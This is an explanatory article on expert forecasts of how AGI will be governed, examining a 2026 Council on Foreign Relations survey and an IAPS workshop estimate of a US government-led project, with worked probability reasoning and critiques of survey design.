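# Expert forecasts of how AGI will be governed, and what drives them

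## The possible outcomes, and what it means to give one a probability

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. If anyone builds it, someone will decide when to train it and how to use it, under rules that may be strict or loose. Several research organisations have asked specialists to forecast how AGI will be governed. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American foreign-policy think tank, surveyed more than 350 people between April and June 2026 about the AI of 2035. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an AI policy think tank, gathered eleven forecasters and policy experts to estimate the chance that the US government will lead the decisive project. Other researchers have questioned panels over several rounds, opened prediction markets, or published their own forecasts. The results include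 percentages, scores, rankings and scenarios, and a reader can compare them only after working out what each one measures.

### Four questions inside one

The question of how AGI will be governed includes at least four narrower questions. One is who decides on development. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025), sets out the main candidates: companies working under government regulation; a single national project modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb; or a joint project of several governments, modelled on the physics laboratory CERN or the satellite organisation Intelsat. *The US Government’s Role In Advanced AI Development*, the report on the IAPS workshop, counts a project as government-led only if the US government both decides whether and when development starts and stops and acquires the finished model.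 A project would not meet this definition if the White House received daily reports on a company's training run and could halt it, but let the company finish and release the model. Many people would still call that government control.

The number of actors able to build frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems of the day, is a separate matter. Company control could mean one dominant firm or many. Bostrom treats these as two versions of his proposal and doesn't favor either, but he notes that when several firms compete, a rival may sell a product that one firm withholds for the public good. CFR's questionnaire, *AI and the Next Global Order*, includes a slider for the number of capable actors, from two or three to dozens.

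A second CFR slider ranged from all major countries following common rules with enforcement mechanisms to each running its own competing framework. Brandt and Segal, in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, report that respondents broadly agreed that rules will stay fragmented but split almost evenly over how many actors will reach the frontier. The respondents therefore treated these as separate questions.

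Strictness is the easiest dimension to overlook. The world would score as highly coherent if every major country enforced the same lenient rule, such as requiring developers to publish a safety report, and as fragmented if each imposed its own strict licensing regime. CFR came closer to measuring strictness when it separately asked whether a treaty with binding obligations and real verification will be in force by 2035, but such a treaty could still forbid very little.

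The answers can combine in different ways. Washington could merge the leading American laboratories into one project, decide when they train, and take the finished system for its own use, while China runs a rival effort, the European Union applies its own law and nobody signs a treaty. That would be a government-led project in a world of fragmented rules. If Washington and Beijing then reached a verified agreement and nothing else changed, the project would be just as government-led, but the rules would be much more coherent.

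The dimensions are still not statistically independent. A government that runs its country's only frontier project may find it easier to sign a treaty on that project's behalf, or the project may discourage rivals from negotiating. A forecaster therefore cannot calculate the probability of a combined outcome by multiplying the separate probabilities for each dimension.

### Dividing the possibilities

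The question of who decides has three possible answers and the other three questions have only two each, which already gives 24 possible outcomes (3 × 2 × 2 × 2) with an average probability of about 4%. Even the most likely outcome could therefore be very unlikely to happen, and which outcome is most likely depends on how the forecaster divides up the possibilities.

The options in a forecast should be mutually exclusive, so that no two can both occur, and exhaustive, so that one of them must. Only then do their probabilities have to add up to 100%. The IAPS researchers divided a government-led project into five forms (a consortium of laboratories, a government laboratory, a private project that moves into a government laboratory midway, a voluntary contract with one company, and legal compulsion of one company) and checked whether each participant's probabilities for the five added up to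 that person's overall estimate for a government-led project. The totals matched exactly for seven of the eleven participants, were off by one percentage point for three, and were off by eight for one.

CFR's question about the most likely frontier landscape in 2035 defines its outcomes less strictly. The options are a US–China duopoly with a large gap over everyone else, a US–China duopoly with several near-peer states, "genuine multipolarity" with five or more actors at or near the frontier, American dominance, Chinese dominance, and "other". Including "other" makes the list exhaustive, but the options may overlap. Two leaders with three near-peers close behind would seem to fit both the second and third options.

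The same question shows how splitting an option can change which one comes first. In an invented example, 40% of respondents expect some kind of US–China duopoly, 28% American dominance, 22% multipolarity and 10% something else. If duopoly were offered as two options and its supporters divided 21% to 19%, American dominance would lead with 28%, although nobody had changed their mind. The same is true of probabilities. The workshop's central estimate for a government-led project, 34%, is well below the 66% left for everything else. But if that 66% were split into three outcomes of 22% each, the government-led project would become the "most likely outcome".

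The choice of options also has a psychological effect, which is more troublesome because it changes the estimates themselves. According to *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, people's probabilities lean towards equal shares across the options listed, possibly because people start by giving every option the same probability and then adjust too little. On a yes-or-no question about a government-led project, they would start at 50%. On a list with the five government forms and one option for everything else, they would start at about 17% for each option, or about 83% for government leadership in total. A later replication, *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, mostly confirmed that wording of this kind shifts estimates, though the effects were weaker than in the original experiments and some items showed no consistent effect. The workshop's sums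 show that participants kept their answers consistent, but they could have done so from any starting point, so the sums don't settle whether the list influenced them.

### What a percentage claims

A probability for a one-off event expresses how strongly a forecaster believes that it will happen. The event can't be repeated to test the probability, but others can check the forecaster's calibration, which is how closely their stated probabilities match how often the events occur. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about three in ten of the events they give a 30% chance will happen.

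AGI surveys produce several figures between 0 and 100 that look like probabilities but aren't. A score of 30 on CFR's governance slider is a position between two descriptions of the world, not a 30% chance of anything. Similarly, if 54% of respondents expect frontier capabilities to spread widely, the chance of that happening isn't necessarily 54%, because each of those respondents might be barely persuaded or nearly certain.

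Many of the genuine probabilities are conditional: they give the chance of one event on the assumption that another occurs. The workshop's 34% is of this kind. It is the chance that a US government-led project builds and acquires the first AI system to make research on AI algorithms ten times faster, assuming that such a system first appears in the United States by the end of 2035. To get the chance that both things happen, multiply:

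P(US first by 2035 and government-led) = P(US first by 2035) × P(government-led, given US first by 2035)

If the system had a 60% chance of appearing first in the United States by 2035, a figure chosen only for illustration, and a 34% chance of being built under government leadership in that case, the probability of both would be 0.60 × 0.34 = 0.204, or about 20%. Out of a hundred possible futures, sixty would have the system appear first in the United States by 2035. The government would lead the project in about twenty of those and would not in about forty. In the remaining forty futures, the system would appear later, appear first in another country, or never appear, and the 34% does not apply to them.

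The joint probability depends on how likely the condition is assumed to be. If the condition has a 30% chance, the joint probability falls to about 10%, and if it has a 90% chance, the joint probability rises to about 31%. Two people can therefore agree on the 34% conditional probability and still disagree by a factor of three about how likely a government-led AGI project is in the next decade.

Conditional questions can help officials compare policies. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organisation RAND, point out that an official who knows only that an event has a 20% chance of happening learns little about whether a given policy would change that chance. They recommend asking how the forecast changes under different choices of investment, strategy or diplomacy. Even then, a difference between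 two conditional forecasts may not be the effect of the policy, because the circumstances that lead a government to adopt it may also change the outcome.

### Predicting, recommending and planning

What will happen, what should happen, and what is plausible enough to plan for are separate questions. Writers on AGI governance easily confuse them, partly because the same arrangements (the national project, the joint project, the regulated company) appear in answers to all three.

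Bostrom recommends companies with wide international shareholding, arguing that they compare well with the alternatives on inclusiveness, incentives and practicality, especially if AGI comes soon. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* recommends a project of several governments, arguing that early Intelsat proved that countries can jointly build a commercially and strategically important technology. Both arguments rely on feasibility, which makes the recommendations sound like forecasts, but an arrangement can be feasible and still have only a 5% chance of adoption.

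Surveys can collect recommendations as well as forecasts. The Millennium Project's *Transition from Artificial Narrow (ANI) to Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Governance* (2026) includes a study of 41 potential requirements for global AGI governance and five supranational models, which drew on 335 people from 65 countries. If a panel rates a requirement highly, its members think the world needs it, but they may also think the world will never adopt it.

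Planners use yet another standard to choose which outcomes to consider. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) describes five futures, including a plateau in AI progress and the dominance of a few large firms, and offers them as aids to decision-making rather than as predictions. A paper on US–China competition from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, goes further and starts from the assumption that AGI is imminent or already exists (CNAS, 2026). Sarma and colleagues defend this approach by comparing it to defence planning. Planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability, because it is plausible, would have grave consequences and requires preparation. An unlikely outcome can meet those criteria, so calling an outcome "plausible" doesn't imply any particular probability. One reason the IAPS researchers give for asking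 for percentages is that words such as "plausible" and "likely" suggest very different probabilities to different people.

In one questionnaire, CFR asked respondents both to make predictions and to rank outcomes. Respondents used two sliders to make their predictions. CFR crossed the sliders to form four worlds and asked respondents to rank these by their effect on international stability. A respondent could sensibly rank first the world they considered least likely.

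The separation is not perfect, because forecasts can change what they describe. Sarma and colleagues cite Moore's Law, which began as an observation about progress in computer chips and became a target the industry planned around. The IAPS researchers worry that confident claims that an American government project is imminent could lead other nations to start their own.

### The forecasters and their record

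Scoring a forecast requires resolution criteria, the rules for deciding whether the event has happened. These are hard to write for AGI. Sarma and colleagues observe that forecasting platforms must pick concrete, verifiable tests, which set a narrower and probably easier target than most people's idea of AGI. The IAPS researchers' definition calls for a controlled trial, but they allowed that nobody may ever run it, in which case a panel of experts would have to judge.

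Forecasters often start with a base rate, the share of similar past cases in which the outcome occurred. If governments had led 12 of 30 comparable technology projects, the base rate would be 40%, and the forecaster would then adjust it for how AGI differs from those projects. The set of past cases is called a reference class, and most of the disagreement is about which cases belong in it.

Organisers also choose whom to ask and how. Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate predictions, mostly on questions that resolve within about a year. In the Delphi method, panel members answer anonymously over several rounds, see each other's answers and reasons, and may revise their own. IAPS used a variant called the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), which averages the final estimates without pushing the panel towards consensus.

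These methods earned their reputation on other questions. Sarma and colleagues note that no forecasts about AGI itself have resolved, so no one's accuracy can be scored. A forecast of AGI governance can resolve only after AGI has appeared and outsiders have established who controls it. Even then, a single case couldn't show whether 34% had been a good forecast, because calibration can be measured only over many events.

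A good forecasting record on other questions is weaker evidence of skill on this subject than it may seem. *The US Government's Role* cites strong evidence that superforecasters beat subject experts over about a year, but only limited evidence for longer periods. Sarma and colleagues cite a forecasting tournament on existential risk in which superforecasters and specialists still disagreed substantially about AI after months of structured deliberation. They also cite an analysis of 95 older predictions of when AI would arrive, which found no visible difference between the experts' forecasts and everyone else's. (Language models drafted most of the RAND text and the researchers checked it, but both findings come from earlier published work.) AI researchers know the technology, superforecasters know how to forecast, and former officials know how the US government behaves. No data show how much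 weight each kind of knowledge deserves on this subject, so IAPS invited six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy.

Forecasters could start building a relevant track record on nearer-term questions. Sarma and colleagues favour tournaments on intermediate milestones. In governance, the questions could include whether a particular government will block the release of an AI model before a fixed date, or whether two named countries will sign an agreement that includes inspections.

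## The Council on Foreign Relations survey of 2026

In its survey, CFR mainly asked how many actors will be able to build frontier AI in 2035 and how far the major countries will share rules for it. The questions were about frontier AI rather than AGI, and CFR told respondents only that the frontier would have advanced considerably by 2035. CFR did not ask what respondents had in mind, so one may have pictured machines that outperform people at almost everything, and another a much better version of today's chatbots. The answers are relevant to the governance of AGI only if AGI exists by 2035, or if whoever leads in 2035 goes on to build it.

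### Who answered

CFR emailed the survey to its individual and corporate members and to members of the Council of Councils, a network of foreign-policy institutes that it convenes. It received 362 responses between 30 April and 16 June 2026, and Brandt and Segal published the results on 30 July. The questionnaire had four sections and was meant to take 10 to 12 minutes, but 119 respondents answered only the first two sections, while 237 addressed all four. The main forecasts come from the first two sections. The questions about treaties and standards come from the third, so far fewer people answered them, and those who stopped early may have held different views.

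Of the 362 respondents, 232 filled in the optional profile. Of these, 84% were based in North America, 5% in Europe and 3% in East Asia and the Pacific. The survey asked several questions about China, but only about seven of those who gave a location were based in the region that includes it. Brandt and Segal describe the respondents as voices from around the world, but only 16% of those who gave a location were based outside North America. Depending on where the other 130 lived, the North American share of the whole sample could be anywhere from 54% to 90%.

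A more international panel was possible. For *Welcome to 2036*, Aylward, Engelke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 447 people for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, and only about half were US citizens. Citizenship and residence are different measures, but the difference between the two panels is large. The panels were closer in age. About three-quarters of the Atlantic Council's respondents were over 50. Of the CFR respondents who answered the age question, 69% were 50 or older, 41% were at least 65, and only 1% were under 35.

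The CFR respondents also rated their knowledge of international relations above their knowledge of AI. On a scale from 1 (limited) to 5 (deep expertise), 73% gave themselves a 4 or 5 for international relations and 39% for technical developments in AI. About 17% named AI or computer science research as their main field, and 10% worked for AI laboratories or infrastructure companies. This mix suits a question about whether governments will agree on rules better than one about how many organisations will be able to build the best systems, which depends heavily on the cost of training them. Brandt and Segal's text breaks down the capability answers by age but not by technical knowledge, so readers can't tell from it whether the 39% expected something different from everyone else.

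Some respondents may have discussed the subject with the organisers beforehand. According to CFR's *CoC Fifteenth Annual Conference Report 2026* (2026), the Council of Councils held a workshop called "AI and the Next Global Order", which is also the title of the survey's project. Six groups at the workshop examined six topics across four possible futures, and the topics match the six headings in the policy section of the questionnaire. Anyone who attended before filling in the questionnaire would have had the organisers' categories and their colleagues' opinions fresh in mind.

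### What the two sliders recorded

Respondents made each forecast on a slider from 0 to 100. On the capability slider, 0 meant two or three capable actors, and on the governance slider, 0 meant common, enforced rules.

Brandt and Segal reversed the governance scale when they reported the results, so a higher score means more coherence. The mean was 32 and the median 29 on this reversed scale, which correspond to 68 and 71 on the slider that respondents saw. The reversal is easy to miss because the notes at the end of the article give the original coding. A reader who applied that coding to the mean of 32 would wrongly conclude that the experts expect fairly coherent rules. The capability scale is also reversed in the age breakdown, where a median of 67 among respondents aged 35 to 49 means that they lean towards concentration.

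More than 80% of respondents scored the coherence of governance below 50, and 52% scored it below 30. Even if many of them used the scale carelessly, it's hard to read the panel's scores as a forecast of common rules.

The meaning of a score of 30 is much less clear. The coherent end of the slider requires common rules, compliance by all major countries, and enforcement, and the world could fall short on any of the three. A respondent could reasonably give a 30 to a world in which the United States, China and the European Union adopt identical testing rules that nobody enforces, or to one in which Europe, Japan and Canada enforce a single code that the United States and China haven't joined. The same score could therefore reflect a need for inspectors or a need for more member countries. A world in which most major countries have no AI rules doesn't fit either end of the slider.

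A single score also doesn't show how uncertain the respondent is. Someone convinced that governance will be a half-finished patchwork of agreements would answer 50, but so might someone who thinks full coherence and full fragmentation are equally likely and a patchwork is the least likely result. CFR asked respondents to rate their confidence in each estimate on a five-step scale, and Brandt and Segal report that they were humble about their answers. A low rating doesn't show which other outcomes a respondent has in mind, so readers can't use the ratings to convert a score into a probability.

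### Why respondents disagree about who can build frontier AI

About 46% of respondents expect frontier AI capability to remain concentrated, and 54% expect it to spread. Most chose positions well towards one end of the scale or the other, and only 10% scored between 40 and 60.

In *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, a summary for general readers, Brandt and Segal attribute the division to two views of how AI will develop. One group expects scaling laws to hold, meaning that larger models trained with more data and computing power will keep improving reliably, so frontier models stay expensive and few can build them. The other group expects new algorithms, chips or other breakthroughs to make frontier models smaller and cheaper. This is a sensible guess, but CFR didn't ask respondents about scaling. In their longer results article, Brandt and Segal were more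 cautious and also suggested that respondents might have understood diffusion in different ways.

The second explanation deserves at least as much weight, because the questionnaire doesn't define "actor" and respondents could count either companies or countries. Suppose that in 2035 ten American and ten Chinese companies can all build frontier systems. A respondent who counts companies would place this world well towards "dozens of actors", while one who counts countries would place it at the opposite end, even though they agree about every fact.

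The moving frontier could cause a similar misunderstanding. Cheaper methods would let many more organisations build systems as good as today's best, but the richest laboratories could apply the same methods with far more chips and stay ahead. In 2035, dozens of actors would then have AI that met the 2026 standard for frontier systems, but only two or three would have AI that met the 2035 standard. That world is concentrated under CFR's definition, though a respondent who overlooked the definition would call it diffuse.

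Expectations also differ by age. Brandt and Segal report that 61% of the 65 respondents aged 35 to 49 expect concentration, compared with 53% of the 64 aged 50 to 64 and 32% of the 95 aged 65 and over. Chance is a poor explanation for the 29-point gap between the youngest and oldest of these groups, because the standard error of the difference would be about 8 points in random samples of this size. The 8-point gap between the two younger groups could easily be due to chance.

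The overall majority for diffusion therefore depends on the oldest respondents. In the two younger groups combined, about 74 of 129 people, or 57%, expect concentration. If the three age groups had counted equally, the result would have been nearly even, with 49% expecting concentration. The 54% figure partly reflects who belongs to CFR and its partner institutes, and a different membership could have produced a majority for concentration. This doesn't show that the younger respondents are right, and age may be a proxy for something else, such as familiarity with the technology or a habit of thinking about countries rather than companies.

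### Which of the four worlds respondents expect

The four worlds that CFR formed from the sliders differ in how many actors can build frontier AI and in whether governance is fragmented or coherent. Governance is fragmented in Contested Hegemony, which has few builders, and in Fragmented Multipolarity, which has many. It is coherent in Regulated Bipolarity, which has few builders, and in Inclusive Governance, which has many. CFR had respondents rank the worlds only by stability, so readers have to infer from the sliders which world respondents expect.

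The published totals narrow down the answer without settling it. Take 100 respondents, of whom 80 expect fragmented governance and 46 expect concentrated capability. Only 20 of the hundred don't expect fragmentation, so at most 20 of the 46 can be among them. The remaining 26, at least, must expect both concentration and fragmentation, which puts them in Contested Hegemony. At most, all 46 belong there. The same reasoning applies to the 54 who expect diffusion: between 34 and 54 of them must be in Fragmented Multipolarity. In general, if a share A of a group gives one answer and a share B gives another, the share giving both must satisfy:

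max(0, A + B − 100%) ≤ share giving both ≤ min(A, B)

The two ranges, 26% to 46% and 34% to 54%, overlap. The two fragmented worlds must add up to 80%, so if one rises, the other falls by the same amount.

| World | Fewest possible in Contested Hegemony | No link between the two answers | Most possible in Contested Hegemony |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contested Hegemony | 26% | 37% | 46% |
| Fragmented Multipolarity | 54% | 43% | 34% |
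| Regulated Bipolarity | 20% | 9% | 0% |
| Inclusive Governance | 0% | 11% | 20% |

The middle column assumes that people who expect concentration are as likely as others to expect fragmentation. Fragmented Multipolarity would then be the more common expectation, but a moderate link between the two answers would reverse the order. The two worlds would tie at 40% each if 87% of those who expect concentration and 74% of those who expect diffusion also expected fragmentation.

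Someone might plausibly associate concentration with common rules, because two or three powerful builders can strike a deal that dozens could never manage. The opposite link is also plausible if the builders are expected to be the United States and China, whose rivalry might be thought to prevent any deal. The exact limits could also move, because "more than 80%" could be a few points higher than 80%. At 84%, for instance, Contested Hegemony would range from 30% to 46% and Fragmented Multipolarity from 38% to 54%, and either could still be the larger.

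Each dot in the scatterplot published with the results shows one respondent's answers to both sliders, so counting the dots in each quarter would give the share of respondents in each of the four worlds. For people near the middle of a slider, a difference of a point or two would change which world they were counted in, but few people were near the middle of the capability slider.

### Treaties, standards and the power of companies

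The questionnaire's strictest question on international agreement is about a binding treaty with verification. CFR excluded treaties that rely on voluntary reporting and gave the International Atomic Energy Agency's safeguards as a comparison. The agency's inspectors check that countries aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons. Respondents chose one of five answers, from "very unlikely" to "very likely".

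Brandt and Segal give no percentage for the treaty question in their text, and readers can't infer one from the governance slider. The question doesn't specify how many countries must join or which ones, so a verified treaty among fifteen middle-sized states would count even if the United States and China ignored it. A respondent could therefore consistently call a treaty likely and still expect fragmented governance. The low coherence scores suggest that the panel doubts there will be a treaty covering all the major powers, but the question also includes narrower treaties.

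On who might bring about an agreement, the largest group of respondents chose a US–China bilateral agreement, and many also expected the European Union to be an important driver. In the summary, Brandt and Segal write that experts consider a US–China agreement the path most likely to produce binding governance, but they add that its prospects are dim given relations between the two countries.

CFR asked respondents to assume that a binding multilateral framework emerges by 2035, so they had to answer this question whether they gave such a framework a 2% chance or a 60% chance. A US–China agreement could therefore be the most likely driver on the list and still be unlikely to produce a framework, and the US–China talks of September 2026 neither confirm nor refute the answer. CFR also offered seven options, including "other", so an option could come first with as little as 15% of the answers.

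Brandt and Segal report that respondents expect different markets and governments to adopt competing requirements for safety, security and transparency. At least two of the options in the questionnaire fit that description. One was that several powerful states will each set standards unilaterally, and another was that no single actor will set them and they will remain fragmented. In the first case, a company that wants to sell in the United States and China must satisfy two strong governments, while in the second it may not have to satisfy any.

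The survey asked whether the frontier landscape in 2035 would be a duopoly, multipolar or dominated by one country. The answers could help explain the split on the capability slider. If many people chose a US–China duopoly and also moved the slider towards "dozens of actors", they were probably counting companies on the slider and countries in the list. The distribution of answers isn't in the text of the results article, so this explanation is untested.

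The survey questions most relevant to the contest between companies and governments were about leverage, which CFR defined as independent economic, political or military power. 75% of respondents expect nonstate actors to gain leverage relative to states by 2035, and nearly 70% chose frontier laboratories and large technology firms as the type of nonstate actor likely to gain most. These answers make continued company control look more plausible, but they aren't a forecast of it. A company can become much more powerful and still lose the final decision over its most important model, and its growing power might be why a government intervenes.

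Respondents were also pessimistic about domestic regulation. Only 5% expect regulators, courts and similar institutions to have kept pace with AI by 2035. Brandt and Segal conclude that almost all the experts agree that governments are failing to keep up. The 5% figure doesn't quite establish that, because the other 95% includes anyone who chose the questionnaire's middle answer, "neither lagging nor keeping pace".

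### What an accident, a treaty or a conflict would change

CFR then asked respondents to rate how much each of seven events would shift their estimates on the two sliders if it occurred within the next three years. The results for four of the events cover both dimensions.

| Event | Effect on who can build frontier AI | Effect on international rules |
|---|---|---|
| Serious AI accident | More than 60% expect concentration | More than 70% expect more coherence; 9% expect minimal effect |
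| Binding treaty | 43% expect concentration | More than 70% expect more coherence |
| US–China conflict | 53% expect concentration | 53% expect more fragmentation |
| Large protests against AI | 22% expect concentration, 25% diffusion, 54% minimal effect | 44% expect more coherence; 35% expect minimal effect |

Most respondents expect both an accident and a US–China conflict to leave fewer builders. Most also expect an accident to make the rules more coherent and a conflict to fragment them. Taken together, these majority views imply a move towards Regulated Bipolarity after an accident and Contested Hegemony after a conflict. The bounds calculation shows that at least 30% of respondents expect an accident to bring both concentration and coherence. For a conflict, the guaranteed minimum expecting both concentration and fragmentation is only 6%, so far fewer people could expect Contested Hegemony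 than the two majorities suggest.

Adopting a binding treaty would almost by definition move the world toward the coherent end of the governance slider, which consists of common rules with enforcement. The more interesting result is that a substantial minority didn't predict this. They may expect countries to sign and then cheat, or they may have been thinking of a treaty with few members. Brandt and Segal were surprised that 43% expect a treaty to concentrate capability. They suggest that these respondents had nuclear arms control in mind, where agreements were designed to limit the number of countries with the weapons.

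All these ratings are relative to the respondent's starting point. Someone who already puts the world of 2035 at the concentrated end of the slider has little room to move further, and might report that nationalization or war would change nothing. "Minimal effect" can therefore mean that the respondent either considers an event unimportant or expects the same result without it.

The summary is least reliable on accidents. Brandt and Segal write there that more than 70% of respondents consider a serious AI accident the most likely trigger for change, but respondents were not asked which trigger was most likely. They rated what an accident would do if it happened, and more than 70% said the same about a treaty. An event's chance of bringing about change also depends on how likely the event is. Suppose a serious accident has a 10% chance of occurring and a 90% chance of leading to common rules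 if it does, while mass protests have an 80% chance of occurring and a 30% chance of leading to common rules if they do. Protests would then be the more likely trigger, with a 24% chance of both occurring and leading to common rules, compared with 9% for an accident.

The 70% figure applies only to the event CFR specified, a serious accident or security incident with international repercussions. An incident that harms several countries gives all of them a reason to agree on rules. An equally deadly one within a single country might lead that country to write strict rules of its own, which would increase fragmentation. In the results article, Brandt and Segal describe the event more broadly, as an accident with consequences for national security or public safety, which would include the domestic case.

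Brandt and Segal's description of a finding about poorer countries also differs in meaning from the survey question. They write that 64% of respondents think the Global South would need a fundamental change in how AI is built, towards less resource-intensive models, before it could benefit meaningfully. CFR asked which mechanism would be most likely if new development pathways emerged, and none of the four options mentions a change in how models are built. The closest option is that AI becomes a general-purpose technology available at low cost, which could also happen if companies cut their prices or governments paid for access.

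More than 65% of respondents also expect frontier capability to spread if an open-source model matches the frontier, or if a Global South coalition forms with its own computing infrastructure. More than 60% expect the nationalization of a leading laboratory to concentrate it. CFR's wording covers both formal nationalization and direct state control in any country, so it includes the US government buying an American company and the Chinese government taking control of a Chinese one. CFR did not ask respondents how likely they considered either, so the survey gives no estimate of the chance that a government will run the project that builds AGI.

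## The IAPS workshop on a US government project

IAPS asked a narrower version of that question. In *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*, Bill Anderson-Samways and Oscar Delaney report on the three-hour workshop behind the 34% estimate for a government-led project. Other writers had already made confident predictions in both directions, and users of the forecasting platform Metaculus put the chance of a government project at 13%, though they were forecasting a differently defined system. Anderson-Samways and Delaney say that none of the existing probabilities came from a structured forecasting method or drew on expertise in the US government.

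### The question

Participants assumed that by 31 December 2035 a US developer would build AIR-10, IAPS's name for the first AI system to speed up AI research tenfold. They then estimated the probability that a government-led project would build and acquire it.

With an AIR-10 system, a leading research team makes ten times its usual progress on algorithms and new model designs. Faster work on chips or on engineering large training runs doesn't count. In the ideal test, some teams would work for ten weeks without any AI made after 2022, others would work for one week with the new system, and judges would compare the results without knowing which teams had used it. A system could pass this test and still be poor at law or medicine, so AIR-10 need not be AGI. IAPS chose it because automated AI research could lead within a few years to systems that do nearly all remote work, although experts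 disagree about whether it would.

A system's nationality depends on who controls it. AIR-10 counts as American if Americans or American companies make the main decisions, or if an American entity owns its intellectual property, even if its data centres are abroad.

A project counts as government-led if the government controls when development starts and stops and acquires the finished model. Formal authority over development is enough, so a company can do the daily work. The company can also keep a copy of the model, provided that the government can use its own copy as it likes.

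If the White House can halt a company's training run but lets the company finish and release the model, the effort does not count as a government project, because the government never acquires the model. Anderson-Samways and Delaney also give the opposite case, in which a company trains a model without government involvement and a law then requires it to hand over a copy because the model has military uses. In that case the government acquires the model but never controlled its development.

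A combination of the two could count, however. It would require no government laboratory and very little public money, only power over training and a right to a copy. Although the researchers call their definition stringent, and it does exclude a lot, a fairly hands-off arrangement might still satisfy it. Unless the discussion of edge cases at the start of the workshop cleared this up, some participants may have been forecasting a new Manhattan Project while others were forecasting a pair of new laws.

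### The panel

IAPS drew up a list of 82 candidates from authors of relevant publications, think-tank staff, former officials and its own contacts. It invited 26, looking for a mix of people who knew the US government, understood AI development or had a strong forecasting record. Eleven took part, of whom six were professional forecasters and five were policy experts. Between them, the policy experts had worked at the Department of Defense, a Department of Energy laboratory, the Central Intelligence Agency, the intelligence community's research agency (IARPA), and the public-sector divisions of two major AI companies.

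Eleven participants is a normal number for this kind of exercise. In *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, Hemming, Burgman and colleagues cite evidence that groups improve little beyond 6 to 12 members. Selection is a bigger worry, because IAPS recruited partly through its own network and 15 of the 26 people it invited did not take part. Former defence and intelligence staff may know better than forecasters what their agencies would be willing to do, or they may find it easier to imagine those agencies in charge.

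### The procedure

The standard IDEA protocol has two rounds of private estimates. Between them, participants discuss their differences to clear up ambiguous wording and share evidence.

IAPS fitted this into a single online session:

1. Peter Wildeford, a professional forecaster, trained participants in giving probabilities and ranges.
2. The organisers went over the definitions, which participants had read beforehand.
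3. Participants entered their forecasts and reasons in an app, without seeing anyone else's.
4. The organisers revealed all the entries under pseudonyms, and participants could revise their own.
5. The organisers showed data on how past American technologies were developed, and participants could revise again.
6. A facilitator from RAND led a discussion of the disagreements.
7. Participants entered their final forecasts.

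Showing the historical data only after the first forecasts was good practice. Hemming and colleagues recommend this order in their guide because people tend to fix on the first numbers they see.

For every question, participants gave a central estimate and a 90% interval. An interval is much harder to understand for the probability of a one-off event than for a quantity with a true value, such as the number of starfish on a reef, because nobody will ever observe the probability. IAPS therefore asked participants to imagine a perfectly rational forecaster with all the information that anyone could gather, and to give the range they were 90% sure would contain this forecaster's answer. They practised by giving ranges for Metaculus forecasts, such as the chance that Iran would possess a nuclear weapon before 2026.

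A wide interval therefore means that the participant thinks better information or better reasoning could change the answer a lot. For one-off events, Hemming and colleagues' guide has organisers ask for the lowest plausible probability, then the highest, then a best guess. It attaches no confidence level to the range, which avoids asking people how confident they are in their own probabilities. IAPS kept the ranges, although some of the protocol's developers advise organisers to discard them afterwards because their main use is to make people think about how they could be wrong.

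### The estimates

Participants put the chance of a government-led project at 34% on average, with a 90% interval of 11% to 61%. The forecasters averaged 28% and the policy experts 40%. Participants also estimated the chance of each of the five forms such a project could take.

| Form | What happens | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Consortium | The government coordinates two or more laboratories, public or private | 14% |
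| Private contractor | One company agrees to build the system under contract | 9% |
| Government laboratory | One government laboratory builds the system from start to finish | 4% |
| Nationalization | A private laboratory starts the project and a government laboratory finishes it | 4% |
| Legal compulsion | The government forces one company to build the system | 3% |
| Any government-led project | | 34% |

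The five estimates add up to the overall figure: 14 + 9 + 4 + 4 + 3 = 34.

The 4% for nationalization covers only a takeover in the middle of the project. A company nationalized before the decisive training run began would count as a government laboratory, and one nationalized and combined with another laboratory would count as a consortium. If the government waited until the system was finished, the project would not count as government-led. The participants may therefore put the chance that the government takes over an AI company at some point well above 4%, but the workshop gives no figure for it.

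Participants also gave a 46% chance that the Department of Defense or an intelligence agency would make most of the decisions about developing and using the system, assuming a government-led project builds it. The policy experts averaged 53% and the forecasters 40%.

The two main estimates give a rough probability that the military or an intelligence agency runs the decisive project, still assuming that AIR-10 first appears in the United States by 2035:

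0.34 × 0.46 = 0.156, or about 16%

This is only approximate, because multiplying two averages doesn't generally give the average of the individual products. Suppose one participant gives 60% for a government-led project and 60% for military control, while another gives 10% and 30%. Their combined probabilities are 36% and 3%, which average 19.5%, but multiplying their average answers, 35% and 45%, gives just under 16%. In the workshop, the experts gave higher answers than the forecasters to both questions, which also makes the product of the averages too low, but only by a tiny amount. Multiplying within each group first gives about 21% for the experts and 11% for the forecasters, and the average over all eleven people is again about 16%. Differences within each group could still shift the result.

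The 11% to 61% interval is also an average, of eleven lower ends and eleven upper ends, and it can hide disagreement. If one person's range were 5% to 15% and another's 55% to 65%, the averaged range would be 30% to 40%, which overlaps with neither person's range. Hemming and colleagues recommend the method for its simplicity but acknowledge that, in large re-analyses of past studies, it performed poorly compared with fitting a probability distribution to each person's answers and averaging the distributions. IAPS tried that approach and two others as a check and reports that the results were not dramatically different.

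### Why participants expected a government project, or didn't

IAPS collected participants' comments, grouped similar ones and counted how many people made each. These counts are a poor guide to how much a point mattered, because people can agree that an event would make an outcome more likely and still consider the outcome remote. The most widely shared reason on any question came from five participants, who said that the government would be more likely to compel a company by law if a military adversary developed very advanced AI. Legal compulsion still received the lowest estimate of the five forms.

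Three participants argued that national security could push the government to lead an AGI project, particularly if China seemed close to matching or overtaking the United States. One noted that a congressional commission on China had already called for a Manhattan Project for AGI. One cited the government's long involvement in high-risk technology, although someone commented that it has led fewer such projects since the Cold War.

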